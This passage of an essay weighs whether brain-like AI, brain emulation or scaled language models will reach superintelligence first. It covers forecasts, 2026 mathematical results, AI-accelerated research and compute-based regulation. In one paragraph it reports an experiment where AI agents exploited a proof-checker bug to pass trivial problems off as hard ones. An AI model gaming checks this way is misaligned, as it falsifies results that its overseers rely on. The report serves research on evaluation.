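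Chalmers finds it implausible that evolution has already reached a peak at which no small change to the human design would make it more intelligent. The brain certainly works under limits that have nothing to do with thinking, such as the width of the birth canal and the food a hunter-gatherer could find.

### Which improvements need an understanding of the brain?

Steven Byrnes lists several ways to improve on the brain in *Foom & Doom 1*. An emulation could have some of them without anyone knowing how the brain learns:

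| Improvement | What engineers would need | Possible for an emulation nobody understands? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster chips and connections | Yes |
| Copies | More chips | Yes |
| Merging what copies have learned | Knowledge of how the brain stores what it learns | Probably not |
| More neurons | Knowledge of where to put them and how to connect them | Probably not |
| More curiosity, less interest in status and gossip | Knowledge of the circuits that produce drives | Only by choosing whom to copy |
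| More of whatever distinguishes geniuses | Knowledge of what that is | Only by choosing whom to copy |

Emulation would therefore make minds faster and more numerous, but most of the changes that might make them think better depend on understanding the design. Someone who had worked out the brain's learning method could add neurons by changing a number in a program.

It is less clear how much the extra neurons would help. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined many studies of brain volume and IQ and found a correlation of 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, almost twice as many as a person, but has not developed anything comparable to science. Byrnes could answer that whales have different drives and no hands, but the comparison still shows that extra neurons help little without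 the rest of the design.

Byrnes nevertheless expects the step beyond human level to be easy. He thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that language models can reach superintelligence, it takes millions. One objection, in the style of Paul Christiano, is that companies would use speed, size and copying earlier to make up for weaknesses in an unfinished design, so these advantages would help the system reach the human level but not carry it further. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the system back at that point, and he can't think what. A shortage of reliable feedback is one possibility, and it also matters for his other main argument.

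### Does imitation have a ceiling?

Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation quickly gives them impressive abilities, but he thinks existing human knowledge limits how far it can take them. A brain-like learner would resemble AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. It would have to learn from scratch, and the same process that brought it to the human level could take it further with a little more training.

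DeepMind's experiments with Go support part of this. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues trained one network to predict the moves of human experts. They trained another, AlphaGo Zero, only by having it play against itself. The first network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier.

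But that earlier program had also become superhuman, and it had begun by imitating human moves in about 30 million positions before improving by playing itself. Imitation can even make a program somewhat better than the people it imitates. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached about 1,500, because the players made different mistakes and the network could favour the moves most of them agreed on. The effect disappeared when they used stronger players' games. So imitation alone seems to limit how good a program can get, but a program can pass that limit if it goes on to learn in other ways.

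The comparison with AlphaZero also overrates the brain, because every game of chess ends with a definite result and a program can play millions of them, while life gives slower and less certain feedback. Everyone who has ever lived has had the brain's learning method, and nobody has become superintelligent. Byrnes would say, reasonably, that small skulls and short lives held people back. But people get worse at unfamiliar reasoning problems from early adulthood, even while their knowledge grows. A machine would escape this decline if ageing cells cause it, but if the learning method itself becomes less flexible with use, a longer life would help much less than Byrnes expects.

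### The mathematics of 2026

New mathematics is a good test of the human-level ceiling, because nobody can imitate a proof that doesn't exist yet. Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, but an unreleased OpenAI model had already done a great deal with much less guidance. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that three were withdrawn because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

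Later that month, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponentially more time as the problem grows. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many other results in computer science had relied on the hypothesis. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that its model found the central algorithm with no human input. A system that could only repeat what people had written would have been more likely to defend the hypothesis than to refute it. Language models, as companies now train them, can evidently go beyond existing human knowledge.

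It is harder to say how much of this came from training that goes beyond imitation. Models now get much of their training this way, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. In 2025, DeepSeek tested the value of reinforcement learning directly by taking a model that had learned only to predict text and training it further by rewarding correct answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on an American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

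Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) let models make hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that the versions without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as the versions with it. The extra training had made the models more reliable, but they already seemed able to find the answers before it. These models were much weaker than those behind the proofs of 2026, and outsiders can't repeat the test on a model that OpenAI hasn't released. The new results probably depend on both kinds of training, plus a great deal of computation on each problem.

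Byrnes doesn't expect even reinforcement learning to turn language models into superintelligence. He says, for example, that they will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Their success in mathematics doesn't disprove this, because a business can't check its plans the way a computer checks a proof. But a brain-like learner would have the same difficulty, so the difficulty isn't a reason to expect such a learner to do better than a language model.

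Genewein and colleagues describe a subtler version of the ceiling, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. A model trained only on writing from before Newton seems very unlikely to develop general relativity. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would get only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s.

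The October results put any such barrier beyond some of the hardest work that leading mathematicians do. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A construction within existing mathematics is still less radical than a new idea of space and time.

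### Is the brain the bottleneck?

The AI researcher François Chollet, who later designed the first ARC puzzles, argued in 2017 that improving the brain alone would gain little. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which says that intelligence belongs to a wider system including the body, other people and culture, and that our environment currently limits it more than our brains do. Chollet pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 150 and that most of them do nothing extraordinary. He also cited feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire normal language. In his view, a machine with an improved brain would still depend on a civilisation that improves slowly. Francis Heylighen similarly expected superintelligence to emerge from people and computers together.

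Chollet further denied that general intelligence exists. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the world contains only a small share of the possible problems, because it is full of regularities. His illustration uses coin tosses. One program always gives heads a 73% chance. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession, which, after M heads and N tails, puts the chance that the next toss is heads at

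(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The first program is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time but useless for one that lands heads 7% of the time. The second, Laplace's rule, starts at 50% and learns to predict either coin well within a few hundred tosses. A person is more general still, and would notice if the tosses kept repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only give heads a probability of about a third. None of the three would work in a world without patterns, but this doesn't matter in practice. Human intelligence is more general than an octopus's in the same sense, which is why people could walk on the Moon without having evolved there.

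Yudkowsky accepted that children need other people, but he denied that this shows how much of their intelligence comes from culture. Children have always grown up among people, so brains that could develop alone would have had no evolutionary advantage. A designer might still be able to build a mind that could. He gave the example of Go, where human masters depend on centuries of accumulated knowledge and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days without any of it.

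Go is weak evidence against Chollet, since a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing. The proofs of 2026 are better evidence. Mathematicians had the same published work as the AI systems and had been using it for years. Since a different kind of mind solved problems that they couldn't, the limit must have been at least partly in their own minds. Chollet's argument, like Heylighen's, remains much stronger in fields such as medicine, where people have to test ideas in the real world.

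His later work is compatible with a narrower version of his argument. Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024) summarises an interview in which he said that language models would never be truly intelligent, but that other approaches to AI might be. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue one of these approaches, which combines neural networks with programs that write programs. So he thinks people can build a general intelligence, whatever his view of how far it could then improve.

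### How far past the human level?

In theory there is plenty of room. Genewein and colleagues use a measure of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, V is the agent's expected reward in it, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers all such environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, far above a person's. But no computer can run AIXI, and crude approximations need enormously more computation for each small improvement. The theory shows that the human level is not a natural maximum, but it doesn't show that anyone can get far beyond it.

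Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to try to go beyond the human level: more computation, a new kind of AI, large groups of AIs, and AI that improves AI. A brain-like design would be a new kind of AI, and could then use the other three. They also argue that a design stuck at the human level might still lead to superintelligence if enough copies could work well together.

Thorstad doubts that intelligence could keep growing quickly for long. Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of a field is no evidence about later stages, when the easy discoveries are gone. Research on computer chips, for example, became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

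Genewein and colleagues use the same figure to argue the opposite. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that humanity's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. This is a good answer to Thorstad while such growth lasts. He can fairly say that it won't last indefinitely, since chips, power stations and factories take time to build.

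Thorstad also points out that a process can't go faster than its slowest part allows, which limits research just as it does a sped-up childhood. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, faster thinking alone can't make the project more than ten times faster.

Another of his arguments is weaker because it relies on ratings that are logarithmic. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But each extra 400 points in chess multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

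Thorstad argues mainly against the idea that machines could become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through long, accelerating growth. Chalmers similarly defined superintelligence as being as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. A machine could far outperform the best people in nearly every field without coming close to that level. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

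A more immediate obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A learner needs feedback on how well it has done, and above the human level people can no longer reliably provide it. Automatic tests can fail too. In a 2026 experiment by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A brain-like learner in the same position would also earn rewards for false proofs, and might get better at finding bugs rather than at mathematics.

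## Which route is likely to arrive first?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Steven Byrnes guessed that brain-like AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. He answered readers who thought this too soon by pointing out that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Others thought it too late, but he replied that recent work on the brain's method gave him little reason to expect success within five years.

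Byrnes (2026) still holds, in his yearly review *My AGI safety research* (4 December), that the brain's learning method differs from that of language models and is more powerful. He copied that passage from the previous year's review with minor updates, so it shows that the results of 2026 did not change his mind, but it adds no new argument. In the 2025 edition, he guessed that the language-model approach would level off before AGI, and admitted that it had not done so yet.

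### Thirty person-years or fifteen million

The best-known forecast for the scaling route is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Byrnes estimates that reaching superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research in their scenario, but would take only zero to 30 person-years with a brain-like design. He expects the brain-like design to take at most about two years of calendar time.

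In *AI 2027*, the leading company is running 300,000 copies of its best AI by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do about 15 million person-years of thinking in a year, or several million in a few months. This makes the final stage fast even though each improvement is hard. Byrnes also expects a fast final stage, but he thinks the improvements will be easy once somebody has made the central discovery.

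Scaling is easier to forecast than a discovery because the trends behind *AI 2027* can be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates back unless AI's own research made up for it. Even with a delay of a year, scaling would produce superintelligence at about the start of Byrnes's range.

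One of the scenario's authors has also estimated when a new design might appear. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If the present approach is *a* years old, the chance that something equally important appears within the next *t* years is

t / (t + a)

The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of another advance as large within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

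The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of *a*. If the brain's method is as unlike today's networks as Byrnes believes, a fairer comparison may be the invention of the multi-layer network, which Alexander dates to 1967. The chance of a comparable invention would then reach 25% after about 20 years. All of these figures cover any new design, whether or not it comes from the brain, so the chance of a brain-like one must be lower.

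Whole brain emulation looks like the slowest route. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, simulated progress towards emulation in 2014 by combining uncertain trends in computing, scanning and neuroscience. Assuming emulation arrives at all, his model gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2059 and a 10% chance before 2040. Scanning has become cheaper since then, but researchers still don't know how to measure the rules by which synapses change.

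### What do other researchers expect?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Most respondents worked at universities, and they answered before nearly all the results described here. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, so someone who thinks language models need one more good idea could give the same answer as someone who thinks they are a dead end.

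A larger survey shows how much the wording matters. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines that could take over every *occupation*, which sounds much the same, the date was 2116. Forecasts that shift by 69 years with the wording are a poor guide to which route will arrive first, and the survey didn't cover routes. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year, reports that by December the well-known figures in the debate did agree that AGI was 2 to 20 years away, allowing for new designs.

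### How much research does AI do?

The results from 2026 are better evidence about scaling than these surveys. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with a mathematician's guidance. An OpenAI model solved or made progress on hundreds of other problems, and the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly perfect within the year. The most important question for which route arrives first is whether these AI systems can also speed up AI research.

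OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI gave more detailed figures in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them:

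| Length of the task for a person | Completed by AI in March | Completed by AI in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The models may deserve only part of the credit, because researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The results also vary greatly by the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of the difficult programming tasks involved in running finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's programming agent had helped produce key insights about the main stage of training.

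Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, relying partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, found that the scores of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Rundown AI, METR thought AI assistance probably caused most of this speed-up, though it had no controlled experiment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

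Google DeepMind found no such acceleration. Decrypt reported in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the laboratory's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The laboratory attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The index is better evidence than his remark, but he may have been referring to newer work.

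If Google's October account is right, scaling still works the old way, through more spending. This favors the view that scaling will win soon over the view that it will win in the 2030s, because budgets and chip factories can't keep growing at this rate. If the Anthropic figures are a better guide, research could speed up enough to make the arrival dates much earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if the trends continue and nobody slows down, though he says they also might not.

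### The billion-dollar company

By early December 2026, no AI was known to have passed Byrnes's test of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to nearly anyone who asked. A later version mostly made a profit but still needed help from people. Individuals have built much larger businesses with AI as an assistant. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported on Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs that a man and his brother built with AI tools. The company expected $1.8 billion in sales that year. But a person chose the business and made the decisions, and Byrnes's test rules out that kind of help.

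No AI has succeeded so far, but that is weak evidence for his view. A company takes time to grow, so an AI that became capable of building one in mid-2026 would probably still be far short of $1 billion. Software also can't open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name, so a person has to step in for legal reasons alone. A smaller project lasting several months would test the same ability sooner.

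### If language models find the brain's method

Scaling and the brain route may not stay separate. A language model could discover the brain's learning method, or something as good, before it became superintelligent itself. Superintelligence would then come from a brain-like design discovered through scaling.

Byrnes replies that language models will remain only research tools, and that it hardly matters to him who makes the discovery. The first reply looks weaker after a year in which models proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for generations. He gives the second because most people who work on AI safety already study the world before the discovery, and he wants to prepare for the world after it. That makes sense for planning safety research, but it gives up the claim that the brain route would arrive first on its own.

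Machines have already found learning rules in narrower settings. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2025) had a population of programs play many games while another network kept adjusting the learning rule they shared. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and did well on games not used in the search. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) gave a language model records of people, rats and fruit flies choosing repeatedly between options that gave rewards at different rates. The model wrote short programs to predict the next choice, then tried to improve the ones that did best on an automatic test. The final programs predicted the choices better than leading models that scientists had written by hand.

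These are small problems, and a computer could score a solution to either in minutes. The search for the cortex's learning method has no such quick test, while companies constantly measure the performance of language models. This difference probably favours scaling, because AI currently helps research most where success is easy to measure. If it sped up all research equally, both routes would get shorter and their order would stay the same.

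An incentive also points the other way. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace. A company in that position would have plenty of ideas and labour but too few chips, so a design that needed a thousandth of the compute would be the most valuable thing its AI could look for.

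### What AI has done for neuroscience

Language models could also help people find the brain's method. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looks back at predictions that neuroscientists made in 2014 and concludes that the field has better atlases, tools and models of the brain because it could use advances in AI. The clearest gains are in mapping, where the software that traces neurons through millions of images is a neural network. Without it, the fly connectomes would have taken far more than 44 years of labour.

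AI can also help researchers choose experiments. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) paired summaries of recent neuroscience papers with versions that had a changed result. Language models picked the real result 81% of the time, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. This suggests that models can absorb patterns from a literature too large for anyone to read. Byrnes expects that literature to matter a great deal, but only after the main discovery, when engineers could use about 100,000 detailed papers to fill in whatever they were missing.

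A more ambitious use is to imitate the brain's activity directly. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice as they watched films. With a little data from a new mouse, the network could predict its neurons' responses, even to kinds of images the network had not been trained on. It could also predict some facts about the neurons' anatomy. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on such a model in an afternoon and then check the interesting ones in a living animal.

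The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided about whether models that predict the brain's responses will help anyone understand the brain. The doubters have a good case about learning. A network that imitates an adult mouse's cortex has copied what the cortex does after learning. The network was trained by backpropagation, so nothing inside it has to resemble how the mouse learned. Recordings of a brain before, during and after it learns something would be more useful to an engineer, but they are much harder to collect.

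### Companies that bet on another design

Several well-funded companies share Byrnes's doubts about language models, although few are trying to reverse-engineer the brain. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. His approach turns a scene into a compact description and predicts how that description will change, rather than generating pictures as Genie does. It can therefore ignore details such as the movement of every leaf.

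Published results for this approach are promising, but the systems don't learn from as little data as a brain does. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues (2025), a group at Meta that included LeCun, trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, about as much as a person would see in 170 years, and then on only 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and succeeded in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time.

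David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and was one of the researchers behind the machine-discovered learning rule, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. The company raised about $1 billion in 2026. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January to work on the data gap, and announced the money before it had published any results. Its founders treat the brain as proof that far more efficient learning is possible. The Thousand Brains Project, whose design follows the cortex much more closely, began with a grant of at least $2.69 million from the Gates Foundation.

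If Byrnes is right about how little compute the work needs, a small budget doesn't rule out a discovery. Case and Danger built AlexNot without a large laboratory. Claude helped with the code and the research, a modest example of a language model helping to build an alternative to language models. Case and Danger have since extended AlexNot to recover known equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy data.

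If one of these approaches succeeds, the large AI companies could probably adopt it quickly. Alexander points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger computers, and those computers now exist. He expects the companies not to pursue new designs as long as scaling keeps working. If it stops working, he expects them to try ideas that have already been proposed, and progress to continue.

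A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* makes a related argument against a sudden breakthrough by a small group. The first working version of a new design will probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, so it will first succeed on a very large cluster. Engineers could also get useful results earlier by training it partly to imitate human text, even if brains don't learn that way. The reply predicts that somebody with a much bigger computer will have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

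The same reply estimates from DeepMind's Go programs that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. How sudden the change would be then depends on how much compute the design needs to reach the skilled level. If it needs 10²⁴ FLOP, 300 times more is 3×10²⁶, which is less than xAI used for Grok 4, so a large company could go from skilled to superhuman in one training run. If it needs 10²⁷ FLOP, the same step takes as much compute as 600 Grok 4s, and the company would have to wait for new data centres. Byrnes's two years are plausible in the first case and very optimistic in the second.

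### Would anyone see it coming?

Much of AI policy relies on scaling being hard to hide. A large training run needs many chips in a building with its own power supply, so governments can find out who is running one. Several laws and proposals therefore set thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) drafted a much stricter international treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ and monitor it above 10²². Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like AI would take about 2×10²² FLOP, and Carlsmith's central estimate implies 10²⁴ for a human childhood.

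| Rule | Threshold | Compared with Byrnes's estimate | Compared with a childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,000 times higher | 100 times higher |
| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP | 500 times higher | 10 times higher |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 times higher | the same |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² FLOP | half as high | a hundredth as high |

Ten H100s running at full speed would perform 2×10²² FLOP in 23 days. At a more realistic speed, the run would take about two months and cost less than $50,000 in chip rental. Only the draft treaty's monitoring rule would cover such a run, and inspectors might still miss it, because the treaty would require chips to be registered only in clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s. The European Commission can also classify a model as risky based on its capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, but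 someone would have to tell the Commission about the model first.

Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known, and that knowing where the big data centres are would help only slightly. He also sees no realistic way to control the research, since it consists of small experiments that people publish freely. The United States once restricted the export of an encryption algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway, and courts eventually found the restrictions unconstitutional.

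Limits on large data centres could change which route comes first. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. A pause that capped only large training runs would slow scaling but not small experiments, which would give researchers more time to develop other designs. Byrnes complains that some of these researchers present their work as the safe alternative to language models, when he considers it the most dangerous research in the field. This is a reason to include research on new designs in any agreement, as the draft treaty does, though enforcing this would be much harder than counting chips.

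Tracking chips would still be useful if the first brain-like systems are inefficient, because the discovery would happen inside a few companies that governments already watch. Tracking could also limit what a small group does with a finished system. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, ten H100s could run about ten minds, while the New Carlisle data centre could run 700,000. A group that wanted many copies would have to rent, buy or steal access to a large data centre. But if a gaming card is enough to run each copy, the hardware is already in people's homes.
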